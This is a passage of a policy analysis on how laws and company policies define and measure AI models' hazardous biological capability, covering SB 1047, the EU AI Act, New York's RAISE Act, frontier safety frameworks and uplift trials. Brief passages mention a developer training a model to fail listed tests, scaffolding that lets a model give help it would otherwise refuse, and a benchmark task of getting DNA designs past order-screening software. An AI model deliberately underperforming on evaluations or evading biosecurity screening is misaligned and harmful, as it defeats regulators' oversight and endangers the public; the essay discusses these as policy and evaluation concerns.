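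The drawback was reduced coverage. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi objected that the law would now become weaker over time instead of stronger. The post cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. Once that much compute costs less than $100 million, the money condition alone determines which models are covered.

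Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 FLOP at the start and the price of computation falls by a third each year. A developer can then use 1.5 times as much compute each year and remain exempt. If better algorithms also make each operation 2.8 times as productive, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, the strongest exempt model improves as if its compute had grown:

1.5 × 2.8 = 4.2-fold a year, or about 75-fold in three years

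Zvi hoped that this would matter little in practice. He reasoned that the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million. A model at that price would then always be weaker than one somebody had already examined, so it could have qualified for the bill's exemption for models shown to be harmless. But this is reassuring only as long as the larger models prove harmless. If tests show that one of them can help with a biological weapon, a cheaper model with the same ability needs safeguards just as much, and the June text would not have required any.

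Later amendments fixed only part of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) accepted that a 10^25 FLOP model might one day be capable of causing the harms in the bill. In response, the committee let a new state body revise the compute threshold from 2027. That body could not change the $100 million figure, and a model had to meet both conditions, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have covered a model that cost $14 million to train. The final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor kept this arrangement and gave the power to revise the threshold to the Government Operations Agency.

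Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His concerns included which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by Zvi, reproduces the veto message, in which Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. The June change had made the bill more open to that criticism, though the original clause would also have missed many specialised models.

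### The European version

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a "high-impact capabilities" standard and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. The article also lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

The word "impact" makes this clause wider than the Californian one. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, so a popular model could qualify without matching the best ones. Counting users makes sense for risks that grow with their number, but it is a poor guide to biological misuse, where a single user may be enough to cause harm.

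The annex also lists the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example. The Commission could therefore take account of a general model's skill with DNA, although the annex sets no threshold score and no weights for the criteria. If the FLOP count is uncertain, the Commission can consider the cost, duration or energy use of training instead.

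Designation lets a public authority, rather than the developer, make the hardest judgement, which is whether a model's number of users and benchmark results make it equivalent to models above the threshold. The drawback is delay, because the Commission has to notice the model first, and an open-weight model may have spread widely by then. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model in this way so far, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so developers have little evidence for predicting how it would weigh the criteria.

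### Fixed and moving references

California's fixed reference and Europe's moving one lead to opposite errors.

The compute needed to match a fixed reference keeps falling. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the requirement halves every eight months. The costs again assume $2 an hour for an H100 chip and no further fall in chip prices.

| Year | Compute needed to match the 2024 reference (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
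|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 2026 | 1.3×10^25 | $18 million |
| 2028 | 1.6×10^24 | $2.2 million |
| 2030 | 2×10^23 | $280,000 |

By 2028, a company the size of the fine-tuning startup could train a covered model from scratch. This estimate is uncertain. If the compute requirement halved only every 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, matching the reference in 2028 would still take about 9×10^24 FLOP and cost $13 million. At either rate, the clause covers more developers every year.

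Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the reference model is. Wiener chose 10^26 because models of that size would be larger than any existing one, so nobody could rule out hazardous abilities without testing them. That is a good reason to test the first few, but not to regulate hundreds of small developers if the tests find nothing. Meta's study of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model trained with somewhat over a third of that compute, found no significant help with planning an attack.

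A moving reference avoids this build-up, but it lets dangerous models fall outside the clause. By Ansari's figure, frontier compute grows 16-fold in two years, and better algorithms add a further eightfold over the same period. A new model that only matches the best of 2024 is therefore behind the best of 2026 by the equivalent of a 128-fold difference in compute, so it plainly doesn't match "the most advanced models". If it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the European presumption doesn't apply either, and the model can be covered only by designation.

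A fixed reference is therefore the better choice for biological misuse, but it should be the first model that tests show to be dangerous, not the largest model at the time the legislature voted. An authority could raise the standard if new evidence showed that models at that level gave no serious help, or if society became better protected, but not because frontier models had advanced.

### New York's distillation clause

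New York's legislature tried to avoid comparing performance. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by applying distillation to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

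Distillation is used here as a proxy for equivalence, on the assumption that a model trained on a stronger model's outputs will inherit much of the stronger model's ability. A developer knows whether it used distillation and how much it paid, so it can tell whether its model is covered without running a benchmark. An outside authority would find this harder to check, particularly if the developer had collected the stronger model's answers without permission.

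The $5 million condition excludes the cheapest and most worrying cases. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for its base model. The distillation in the s1 experiment took about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at that price. A model can also gain the same abilities from better algorithms, without a stronger model, and the clause would not apply to it.

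A distilled model that cost more than $5 million would have counted as a frontier model, but most small companies that made one would still have had no duties under the Act. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. In practice, the clause mainly stopped large laboratories from treating smaller versions of their own models as exempt.

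Morrison Foerster reported that New York has since amended the Act to follow California's SB 53. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause, so the amendment probably removed New York's. Even if the clause remains, it would make little difference to startups, because New York's new revenue test would exempt them.

### General performance and biological hazard

SB 1047's clause and the European standard both compare general performance, but a model can be good at most things without being dangerous in biology. Wiener explained the compute threshold by saying that average performance rises predictably with training compute, but performance on any individual task is less predictable. This is a difficulty for biology because help with a biological weapon is a small group of tasks.

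A developer can remove hazardous biology from the training data and still produce a model that does well in mathematics and code. A clause based on general benchmarks would cover that model needlessly. The fine-tuning startup might make its model much better at laboratory work while its general scores stay the same or fall. The Assembly committee noted OpenAI's claim that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens.

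Among ordinary language models, general ability and knowledge of biology probably rise together. Yi-34B and GPT-4, for instance, were both strong general models for their time, and their scores on the WMDP biology questions were fairly close. General performance is therefore a reasonable first screen for language models. It is useless for the genome-model company, because a model that only processes DNA sequences can't answer questions about law or mathematics.

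The table shows how the two small companies would fare under each clause.

| Clause | Fine-tuning startup | Genome-model company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | No duties, but the original model's developer might have them | Not covered |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | No duties, but the Commission could designate the original model | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Not covered | Not covered |

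The startup's result under the April text depends on a rule about derivative models. SB 1047 placed its main duties on developers of models that were not modified copies of other models. The startup's model is a modified copy, so any duties would fall on whoever trained the original with 8×10^24 FLOP. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a model trained with that much compute would match the 2024 reference if it used the methods of about late 2026. Placing the duties on the original developer is sensible because it has more money and can test before release, and the bill required it to allow for later fine-tuning.

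Under the April rule, however, a company could take a small open-weight model, train it with a hundred times the original compute and still call the result a modified copy. The June amendments closed this loophole by treating a model as new once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. The startup used 1.25%, but by then the 25% limit made no difference to it, because the original model had cost only about $11 million and its developer was exempt too.

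In Europe, the startup's changes are also far below the one-third presumption for modified models, so a designation would most naturally apply to the original model. Article 51 does not cover the genome-model company if its model is not general-purpose, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. Under the RAISE Act, fine-tuning is distillation only if the training examples came from a stronger model, and the startup's 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $140,000.

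A drafter could keep the structure of the Californian clause but change the comparison, so that the clause covers any model that does at least as well as a named reference model on biological tests chosen by a public authority. Models that produce sequences would have a separate reference model. The startup could rely on the original developer's results unless its own training added a substantial amount of biology. The law could apply to the genome-model company for the first time.

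## Defining hazardous biological capability in a rule

A reference model is useful only if somebody has already decided that it is dangerous, which requires a definition of hazardous biological capability. The definition has to specify whose ability the model raises, what it helps them make, how much it helps, what testers compare it with, and whether safeguards count. Drafters often leave one or two of these unspecified, and a company or a court then has to decide them.

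The table divides seven wordings into their parts. SB 1047's wording comes from the bill as the California Legislature amended it in June 2024. Anthropic's thresholds are from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its High and Critical levels in 2026. Google DeepMind's wording is from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and added earlier "tracked" levels in some domains, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

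| Rule | Whose ability | Towards what | How much help | Compared with | Do safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "Non-experts" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | Not stated | No |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Anyone | The same weapons, causing mass casualties | Harm "significantly more difficult" without it | No access to covered models, except exempt ones | No |
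| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | New weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 | No |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The tools of 2021 | No |
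| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Highly dangerous new threats; working alone, regulated ones too | "Enable", or complete the whole process | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Harm "at severe scale" | "Uplift" | Not stated | Unclear |

### Whose ability, and towards what

The Frontier Model Forum reports full consensus among its members only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people, and the companies describe those people slightly differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example, OpenAI requires a background relevant to the task, and Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources. The executive order's "non-experts" could include a chemist with a PhD who has never grown a virus. These differences matter because a test on biology graduates will probably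 produce different results from a test on history graduates.

A definition limited to novices would exempt nearly every biological AI model. A novice can't do much with a DNA sequence, so the genome-model company would have no duties even if its model helped a trained virologist design something new. Microsoft's policy, which the Forum quotes, avoids this by rating a model High if it gives meaningful help to an expert working towards a novel weapon, or to someone with a general scientific education working towards a known one. A statute could use the same two conditions, with either one sufficient.

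A separate condition for state weapons programmes is probably not worth including. Anthropic had one in 2025 but has since replaced it with a condition about a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. A government can already hire specialists and may train its own models, so duties on a 12-person company would do little to stop it.

### How much help counts

Most of these definitions depend on a word like "significantly" or "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

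Putting a number in the statute helps only if the drafter also chooses the right kind of number. Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and another raises it from 40% to 55%. A rule that requires a doubling covers only the model that reaches 2%, and a rule that requires ten extra percentage points covers only the one that reaches 55%. The difference in points is closer to the actual harm, because if N people attempt an attack, the model adds this many successes:

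extra successful attacks = N × (P with the model − P without it)

However, one extra percentage point is a lot if the weapon could kill millions, so a drafter might reasonably require a smaller increase for worse weapons.

Some companies' thresholds also require reliability. Amazon's covers a model that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and one of Meta's refers to people who can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. A statute should leave these words out, because an attacker may need only one success.

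### The baseline problem

Uplift is a difference, so it changes when the baseline changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose testers give novices a harmless laboratory task, and 10% of them complete it using 2021 tools. A law treats a model as hazardous if it raises that figure by at least 20 percentage points. Four companies then each release an open-weight model, one after another.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Gain over the tools of 2021 | Gain over the best tool already public |
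|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 15 points | 15 points |
| B | 40% | 30 points | 15 points |
| C | 55% | 45 points | 15 points |
| D | 57% | 47 points | 2 points |

Models B, C and D are hazardous when measured against a 2021 baseline, but never when measured against whatever is already public, even though novices now succeed nearly six times as often.

The order of release matters too. If C had come out first, it would have shown a gain of 45 points and been hazardous on either baseline. Once D was public, C would be retested against D and show a loss of two points. C's developer would then have no duties, although nobody had changed the model. A company could exploit this by releasing a slightly weaker open-weight model shortly before the one it wanted to sell.

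The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". Amazon and Meta compare their models with what is currently available, while OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, a somewhat more lenient comparison because they included GPT-4.

A reasonable argument for the moving baseline is that if an attacker can download an equally helpful model for free, imposing duties on the fine-tuning startup costs money and prevents very little. This justifies lightening the startup's duties, which a legislature can do without declaring the model harmless. It should not decide whether the model is covered, because every developer could then point to the others' models and nobody would have duties.

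The Forum warns that fixed baselines may be too inflexible in the long run. Testers also cannot recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group. They would have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now put above their results, for example.

SB 1047 partly solved this problem by comparing the world with the model to a world without any non-exempt covered model, so one dangerous covered model could not raise the baseline for another. If A, B, C and D were all covered and none was exempt, the baseline would stay at 10%. But models below the compute threshold still counted as available tools. If A and B were below the threshold, C's gain would fall to 15 points and it would no longer count as hazardous.

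For novices, the simplest fix is to exclude all AI models from the baseline and keep everything else in it current. Testers can run that comparison today, and releases of rival models don't affect it. It works less well for trained biologists, because AI tools such as AlphaFold are now ordinary laboratory software. For them, a list of the tools available on a fixed date is more realistic.

### Whether safeguards count

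Safeguards should not affect whether a rule classifies a model as hazardous. Otherwise, a developer could add a filter, fall outside the law, and then have no legal duty to keep the filter. The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, as the same model as another release but with more permissive safeguards. Someone who stole the weights would get the same abilities in either case.

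SB 1047 went further than the executive order by counting an ability that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. This is sensible for open-weight models, since an attacker can fine-tune them too, but the bill's definition did not limit how much work the experts could do. With enough data and computing power, they could teach biology to almost any model. A drafter should cap the effort at what a plausible attacker could manage.

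Unlike adding a filter, removing hazardous material from the training data changes the information the model contains. Removal should count in the developer's favour if fine-tuning within the cap does not give the model the hazardous ability.

### A proposed common threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the exact wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds and tries to derive a minimum standard that outsiders could check. It finds that the lower biology thresholds describe much the same danger, that of a model giving people with modest training serious help towards a known weapon. The upper thresholds don't match. Google DeepMind has no equivalent, and OpenAI has not published tests for its Critical level.

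The proposed standard starts from expected harm:

Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the number of casualties from a success. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate N or H for biology, since there are hardly any sophisticated modern attacks to learn from. They concentrate on P and divide an attack into stages, each with its own chance of success once the earlier stages have succeeded:

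P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A hypothetical attack with three stages shows why it matters which stages a model helps with. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack properly and a 10% chance of completing each of two practical stages. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A model that makes successful planning certain doubles this to 1%. A model that instead raises the chance at each practical stage to 40% brings the overall chance to 8%, a sixteenfold increase.

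Anterola and colleagues therefore want the threshold to count help only if it is concentrated at the practical stages that now stop most attackers. Experts would estimate the help at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. A model would cross the threshold if the increase in P exceeded a multiple fixed in advance, for example two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. With a multiple of two, more than a doubling in about a tenth of the simulations would be enough.

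This design errs on the side of safety, but it can disadvantage small developers. The less experts know about a model, the more their estimates will vary and the more likely some simulations are to exceed the multiple. The rule could therefore cover the genome-model company mainly because nobody had studied its kind of model.

The standard is not ready for use. Anterola and colleagues call it a "target specification" because nobody has collected the stage-by-stage estimates it needs and no existing test covers the whole standard. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the practical barriers. The standard targets mass-casualty attacks, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. A legislature that wants to prevent smaller attacks would need a lower threshold.

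### Borrowing a company's definition

A legislature might prefer not to define hazardous capability itself, and instead cover any model that crosses the threshold in its developer's own safety policy. A serious obstacle, which Anterola and colleagues found, is that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy did not name in advance the evaluations that would show a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic instead makes that judgement in the system card, the report it publishes with a model.

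Version 3.4 has the same gap. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide the matter. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic stopped prespecifying evaluations in October 2024 and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed often, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. These are good reasons for a company to keep its policy flexible. In a law, the same flexibility would let the developer decide whether it was covered, and outsiders could not predict that decision from the policy.

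The definitions also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded that month that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but said that reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, according to its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026). A statute that copied the April text would have covered many models that Anthropic never meant to include, while one that followed the policy as amended would have let a company narrow the law by itself.

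Company policies don't all cover the same dangers. Anterola and colleagues compare two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A law that borrowed both policies would have covered GPT-5.5 but not the stronger Mythos Preview.

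One company's conduct can also lead another to loosen its policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The fine-tuning startup presumably has no safety policy, so a definition borrowed from company policies would not apply to it and would discourage it from writing a policy.

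SB 53 avoids that last problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds. But as Anterola and colleagues point out, it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework and sets no shared minimum. Anthropic states that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents.

SB 1047 would have been stricter, requiring developers of covered models without an exemption to identify specific tests, and the results that would give reasonable assurance that a model lacked a hazardous capability, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. That division of labour is worth copying, with the statute defining the hazard and the developer or an authority naming the tests in advance and able to replace them later.

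### How California replaced capability with risk

Earlier drafts of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, before that definition was folded into "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, and gives no other reason for it.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For biology, the incident must involve a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. A dangerous ability alone is not enough to meet this definition, because a developer can argue that its safeguards make the harm unlikely.

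This causes limited problems in SB 53, where compute and revenue determine who is covered and the definition mainly determines which risks large developers must assess. The definition would be a bad basis for a capability-based trigger, because a company would have to estimate the chance of an attack, including how well its own safeguards would work, before it knew whether the law applied to it.

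The same definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in a "substantially similar form", from somewhere "other than a foundation model". For example, the risk from a model repeating a textbook paragraph about how a disease spreads doesn't count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connects the definition to advice from the governor's working group, which recommended asking whether AI models create risks beyond those of older technologies such as search engines.

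The words "other than a foundation model" largely solve the baseline problem. A developer can't claim that an answer is public merely because a rival's chatbot gives it too. But somebody could post a chatbot's answer on a website, which is arguably a separate source. A specialised genome model is probably not a foundation model under SB 53, so published sequences from one could also count as public. Excluding all AI-generated material would close both gaps, although it would often be hard to prove where the material came from.

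"Substantially similar form" is harder to apply. Suppose a model gathers facts from 40 scientific papers, resolves the contradictions and explains the result to a beginner. The explanation isn't public, even though every fact in it is. The committee would probably not exempt this, since it distinguishes a search engine that leads someone to information from a model that combines the information and guides the user. The exemption itself doesn't settle the point. A drafter should settle it expressly, because this kind of help is most of what people fear from language models.

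### Narrow and broad wording

A narrow definition might list particular biological agents, or particular tasks with a passing score for each. A startup could use the list to tell whether the duties applied to it. But a developer could train its model to fail the listed tasks while staying good at similar ones, and the list could not include weapons that haven't been invented yet.

Broad wording lets a rule cover harms its drafters didn't foresee. SB 1047, for example, included "other grave threats to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the harms it named. But such wording risks eventually covering most models that are any good at biology, as Anthropic found with the phrase "significantly help" in its own policy. A model that helps scientists in general will also help a malicious scientist, and the startup's whole business is helping laboratory workers. Anthropic could choose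 not to read its policy literally, but a startup can't count on a prosecutor to do the same.

Anthropic's narrower replacement still takes a lot of judgement to apply. The company decided that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this decision depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations.

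The best compromise is probably to be broad about the weapon and precise about everything else. Attackers choose the weapon, so a drafter can't foresee it. The user, the baseline and the permitted fine-tuning are choices for the drafter, and stating them exactly makes evasion no easier. A clause on these lines might read:

> A model has hazardous biological capability if it raises, by at least the published amount, the chance that either of these groups could make or use a biological weapon capable of mass casualties: (a) people with no more than an undergraduate science degree, compared with the resources available to them other than AI models; or (b) a small team of trained biologists, compared with the tools available on the date set by the authority. The increase is measured with the model's safeguards removed and after fine-tuning within the cost limit set by the authority.

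Under this wording, the large laboratory would have to consider both groups. The genome-model company would in practice need to consider only trained biologists, and its assessment might be short if it had trained the model only on crop genomes. The startup could not use as a defense that other chatbots help novices just as much. It could still show that its fine-tuning had added nothing to the original model, but the original developer would then face the harder question of whether that model meets the definition.

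## Measuring biological capability well enough for a legal rule

That clause depends on how much a model raises the chance that somebody could make or use a biological weapon. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require people to try to make one. Testers use substitutes, which range from computer-marked exam questions to laboratory trials that last for months. The quick tests are the least like the real hazard and have produced much more alarming results than the slow ones.

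### Question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A typical question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Experts averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but they could not use AI or consult colleagues.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models before release, has built three more tests of this kind. The experts' averages in the table come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The models' scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5.

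| Test | Subject | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems in virology experiments | 22% | 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 33% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected pathogens | 31% | 65% (GPT-5.5) |
| World-Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge, in free-text answers | All below the model | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

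In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models through eight biology tests, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025. But models still trail experts on ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on it in 2026, compared with 54% for experts.

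A low score, if the testers tried hard, is decent evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help much. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that companies used to rely on below-expert scores to help rule out danger, but leading models now outscore experts on most of these tests.

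Low scores could still clear smaller models, but perhaps fewer than hoped. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models on protocol troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge. Most of the models were open-weight, and some had only seven or eight billion parameters. For most of the 18, the lab could not rule out that they had reached its early-warning level for biology and chemistry.

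These scores are also less precise than they look. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but that margin reflects repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the problems a virologist might meet, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

A statute with a cut-off at 50% could not reliably separate a model that scores 52% from one that scores 48%.

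### Longer tasks with tools

Agentic tests give a model software tools and a job with many steps. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such jobs: designing DNA fragments, getting designs past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert, although it sometimes made basic mistakes, such as submitting code with faulty indentation. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks in which the model uses specialised biological AI models to design proteins. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on every task it did not refuse.

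Results like these suit a rule about a specific ability, because a computer can check whether the design or the code works. But they cover only work done on a computer. A robot program that runs in a simulator, for example, has not produced anything in a laboratory.

The choice of tools also affects the score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, notes that the software around a model can make it more capable than the bare model, and can even enable help that the bare model would refuse. The fine-tuning startup sells a laboratory assistant, presumably with tools attached, so a test of its bare model might understate the capability its customers get.

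### Probing by experts

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely to look for dangerous abilities. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours testing two early versions of GPT-5.5. They asked the model to plan experiments for a given set of samples, and its plan largely matched a real study. The study was still unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answer. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed this ability.

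The scientists later examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that its developer had not trained to refuse. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement.

Red-teaming has no comparison group, and different experts might reach a different view. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) consider red-teaming valuable for showing that a dangerous ability exists, but they don't think it can establish whether a model systematically helps non-experts. An authority could reasonably open an inquiry based on red-teamers' findings, but a developer could not know beforehand whether its model would pass.

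### Trials at a desk

Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biological questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models, and others had only the internet.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a ratio of around 3.5. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. A fourfold legal threshold would be met if the statute used the odds ratio, but not if it used the ratio of accuracies.

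On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, ahead of the experts' 22%. On the molecular biology test they scored only 25%, while models working alone scored 49%, so the novices lowered the models' performance. The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which illustrates how much uplift depends on what the control group has. Only ten people answered the written questions, and the researchers alternated them between conditions instead of assigning them at random.

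The trial by Gupta and colleagues, run for Amazon on an unreleased model, was much larger, with 527 participants who had little technical training, 139 of them in the biology part. Participants wrote attack plans on paper, either with the model or with the internet alone, and some later revised their plans with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

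Gupta and colleagues' decision rule is the part of their study most worth copying. They decided in advance to count a gain as material only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, was at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. By this standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology, even though experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans.

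Requiring all these conditions together makes false alarms rare but increases the chance of missing a dangerous model. For example, a model that was excellent at drafting plans but useless at revising them would not be flagged. The scores are also, unavoidably, experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

Trained people may gain more. In 2026, Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model with PhD-level biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

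### The wet-laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous biology questions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

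Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

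| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The estimate for a typical task implies an 86% probability of at least some benefit, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

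The trial had so few successes that it was much less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How a law measures uplift determines what the trial can rule out. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the effect between ten percentage points worse and seven points better. That is good evidence against an increase of 20 points, but a model that doubled novices' success from 6.6% to 13.2% would also fit the data. The next table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting various increases from the same starting point, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

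| Success with the model | Increase | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 6.6 points (a doubling) | 250 |
| 16.6% | 10 points | 125 |
| 21.6% | 15 points | 65 |
| 26.6% | 20 points | 40 |

A law that treats a doubling as hazardous would therefore need a trial more than three times the size of what appears to be the largest laboratory trial so far. The September review still uses that trial as its evidence on practical work.

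### Why the laboratory and the benchmarks disagree

The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields. It is odd that such a model gave novices so little measurable help.

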